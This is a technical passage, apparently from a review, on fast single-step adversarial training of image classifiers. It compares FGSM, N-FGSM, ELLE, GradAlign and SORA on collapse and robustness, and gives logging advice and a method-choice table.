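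Training took 5.1 minutes with plain FGSM, 6.3 with ELLE and 15.9 with GradAlign. However, ELLE needs extra memory because it processes three additional points per image. Its time saving over GradAlign may also depend on the setting. *SORA* (2026), which benchmarks many fast methods on medical images, lists ELLE among those that need substantially more computation or memory.

### Preventing collapse without a linearity penalty

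#### Shorter steps and added noise

Starting FGSM from a random point and then clipping helps because it shortens the average perturbation, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed. Wong, Rice and Kolter had suggested in 2020 that the randomness helps by making the training examples more diverse. With the recommended step of 1.25 times the budget, the average perturbation is about 0.89 times as long as a full FGSM step. This supports the linear account, because the second-order error grows with the square of the length and so falls by about a fifth.

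They then removed the randomness and shortened the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full step. Diversity also made little difference to PGD training, where forcing every perturbation to a corner of the budget gave 50.6%, compared with 50.5% without the restriction. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) combines both remedies, a linearity penalty and a scaled step.

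In noise-augmented FGSM (N-FGSM), de Jorge and colleagues (2022) add random noise of up to twice the budget to the image, take an FGSM step from there, and don't clip the result back into the budget. The training perturbations are therefore longer than FGSM's, so a shorter step can't explain why the method works.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 with and without ELLE-A. These are accuracies under AutoAttack after 30 epochs.

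| Network | Budget | N-FGSM | N-FGSM with ELLE-A | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 20.6% | 20.5% | 24.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 26/255 | 11.0% | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 16/255 | 20.5% | 21.3% | 26.8% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 26/255 | 3.3% | 12.2% | 14.6% |

At 16/255, N-FGSM alone beats every explicit linearity penalty in the previous table. At 26/255, N-FGSM can still collapse, and ELLE-A prevents this. The figures at 26/255 are weak evidence of useful robustness, however, because a network that gives the same answer for every image would score 10%.

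Long training exposes the same weakness. After 200 epochs on a WideResNet, N-FGSM had 41.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, 13.8% at 16/255 and 0% at 26/255. ELLE had 39.4%, 18.8% and 14.3% at the same budgets. On SVHN, N-FGSM collapsed at 8/255 and above on the long schedule, while ELLE did not collapse at any budget tested.

It is less clear whether N-FGSM keeps the loss linear, because the linearity curves that Abad Rocamora and colleagues plot cover FGSM, ELLE and PGD training, but not N-FGSM. One reason to expect some effect is that averaging a smooth loss over small random noise adds a term proportional to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so training on noisy images discourages positive curvature. But positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in that sum. For the two-pixel loss on which FGSM fails, the eigenvalues are +1 and −1, so the noise term is zero.

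Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, arrived at a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned the logits at the two points instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then removed the alignment term and kept only the noise on the image, which still prevented collapse. Explicitly penalizing misaligned gradients is therefore unnecessary in their setting, though the noise may align the gradients by itself.

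#### Choosing the step from measured curvature

*SORA* describes a method, also called SORA, that leaves the loss alone and adapts the attack. Let g be the gradient at the start of an FGSM step of size α, and g′ the gradient at its end. The ratio

r = sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁

is the share of the starting slope that remains at the end of the step. If the slope falls at a steady rate, it reaches zero, and the loss peaks, at a step of α/(1 − r).

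For the loss d₁ + 0.2d₂ − d₁d₂, the slope along FGSM's path starts at 1.2 and falls to 0.8 after a step of 0.2, so r is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. The formula then gives a best step of 0.2/0.33 = 0.6, which is where the loss peaks along this path.

SORA adds almost no computation, because training already computes both gradients. It averages r over past batches, replaces α in the numerator with the constant 0.02, and caps the step at twice the budget. It then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the resulting value.

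With these settings, the chosen step roughly indicates how linear the loss is. At a budget of 8/255, the step reaches its cap whenever r is above about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the largest step for almost all of training, so the loss kept at least two thirds of its slope on average, even though training did not penalize nonlinearity. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, SORA kept readjusting the step, which suggests stronger curvature.

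SORA's gains were largest on PathMNIST. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained with SORA reached 35.5% accuracy, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM and 0.4% for FGSM. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.6% and N-FGSM 15.5%. The baselines used settings from earlier papers, which favors SORA on an unfamiliar dataset such as PathMNIST. However, SORA's developers report that they searched for better settings for the other methods and found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

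The paper attributes much of the collapse to a lack of variety in step size, but its ablation supports the curvature-based step more strongly. On PathMNIST, removing the curvature-based step cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draw for each pixel cut it by only 0.2 points.

#### Limiting the change in the logits

Some recent methods penalize how far an attack moves the logits. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replace the loss on the attacked image with an upper bound on it. If Δ is the change in the logits, p the clean probabilities and y the correct label as a vector, the bound is

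clean loss + Δ·(p − y) + ¼‖Δ‖².

The bound is quadratic in the logits, not in the input, because it follows from a limit on the softmax's curvature. It doesn't measure the network's curvature, so a steep linear network and a strongly curved one get the same penalty if the attack moves their logits equally. The bound can also be loose. When two logits each move by 4 and the margin falls from 6 to −2, the true loss is 2.1 and the bound is 8.0. You and Lee acknowledge that the bound can penalize too strongly late in training, and one version of their method gradually returns to the ordinary loss.

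They credit the improved robustness to a smoother loss surface. As with CURE, though, a smaller slope could produce much of the same effect.

Pan uses two penalties on the difference between clean and attacked logits, and resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD drops sharply. Without the reset, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, so limiting the logit change under the training attack was not enough to prevent collapse. With it, no runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack reached 50.5% at 8/255. The reset does not rely on any measurement of linearity.

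#### Other norms and sparse attacks

Mehouachi and Jabari change the norm of the training attack according to how concentrated the gradient is. Their theory treats the best perturbation as a fixed point, where the attack direction agrees with the gradient at the perturbed image. Repeated steps are guaranteed to converge if 2ε‖H‖/‖g‖ is below 1. This quantity is the normalised curvature of Srinivas and colleagues multiplied by twice the perturbation budget ε. If the gradient after the first step points the same way as the gradient at the original image, one step is enough, which offers a reason why GradAlign works.

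The condition is strict. Srinivas and colleagues measured normalised curvatures of 24 to 64 in adversarially trained networks, so at a Euclidean budget of 0.1 the quantity would be between about 5 and 13. Those networks were still robust, so the condition is far from necessary for robustness.

Zhong and colleagues report that the alignment penalty GradAlign and adaptive step sizes are ineffective or insufficient against sparse attacks. Training with 20 steps gave 36.2% accuracy under a strong sparse attack, while training with one step gave 0%. Changing all three colours of 20 pixels by the full range moves a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of 7.7, more than four times the longest perturbation possible when each colour value can change by at most 8/255. Linearity close to the image is therefore little help in predicting which pixels matter at that distance.

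The remedy uses soft labels and a loss that balances clean and attacked images. It smooths the loss as a function of the weights, which is a different property from linearity in the input.

### Necessary, sufficient or a sign of health?

If the loss were linear across the whole budget, FGSM would find the worst perturbation during training. The penalties only enforce agreement at a few random points. This weaker condition usually prevents collapse, but it can fail at large budgets, and it doesn't close the gap to multi-step training.

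The evidence that high local linearity is necessary to prevent collapse is weaker. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concludes from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity may be sufficient but is not necessary. The early epochs of FGSM training are consistent with this, since the network does not collapse even with ten times ELLE's linearity error. SORA's results on PathMNIST are also consistent with it, since the network became fairly robust even though its loss was less linear than on CIFAR-10.

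These cases show only that a network can tolerate some nonlinearity. A clear counterexample would be a network that stays robust through single-step training at 8/255 or more while its gradients point in unrelated directions within the perturbation budget, and none of these experiments clearly provides one.

A sudden change in alignment is a better indicator of training health than the level of alignment. During FGSM training on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, alignment declined gradually without any collapse, whereas on CIFAR-10 it dropped sharply. High alignment also does not prove robustness, since Pan's run had well-aligned attacks but 8% accuracy under AutoAttack.

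### What to log and which method to choose

The measurements that need the least compute come from the two gradients that SORA uses. Their cosine similarity, which *SORA* calls PertAlign, shows whether the gradient has changed direction. The ratio r shows how much of the slope is left along the attack path, so it bears directly on claim (c), that the first-order prediction is good enough to find the error. For a quadratic loss, the actual gain divided by the predicted gain is (1 + r)/2. In the two-pixel example, r is −0.67 after a full step, so the formula gives 0.17, which matches the actual gain of 0.2 divided by the predicted gain of 1.2.

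Both can be logged for every batch. In one FGSM run, PertAlign and gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. ELLE's error began to change later than these two measures.

1. Log PertAlign and r for every batch, and watch for a fall relative to the same run's recent values.
2. Every 50 to 100 batches, measure accuracy under FGSM and at least ten-step PGD on a few hundred validation images.
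3. Save the weights and their running average often enough to return to a point before the fall.
4. Test the final network with AutoAttack on images that played no part in these decisions.

The choice of method depends on the budget, the dataset and the length of training.

| Setting | Reasonable first choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 up to 6/255, ImageNet up to 4/255 | Plain FGSM or N-FGSM | Collapse is uncommon on short schedules |
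| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | N-FGSM, ELLE-A or GradAlign | All prevent collapse; GradAlign takes longest |
| CIFAR-10 at 16/255, short schedule | N-FGSM | It beats the explicit penalties |
| Larger budgets or long schedules | ELLE, or N-FGSM with ELLE-A | N-FGSM alone can collapse |
| An unfamiliar dataset | SORA, checked against a short PGD run | Settings tuned on CIFAR-10 may not transfer |

Adding a linearity penalty can reduce robust accuracy at small perturbation budgets. On ImageNet at 2/255, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy under 50-step PGD from 44.5% to 42.2%. At 8/255, it raised that accuracy from 13.3% to 14.6% but cut clean accuracy from 43.3% to 38.0%. Multi-step training remains the safer choice at large perturbation budgets if enough compute is available.
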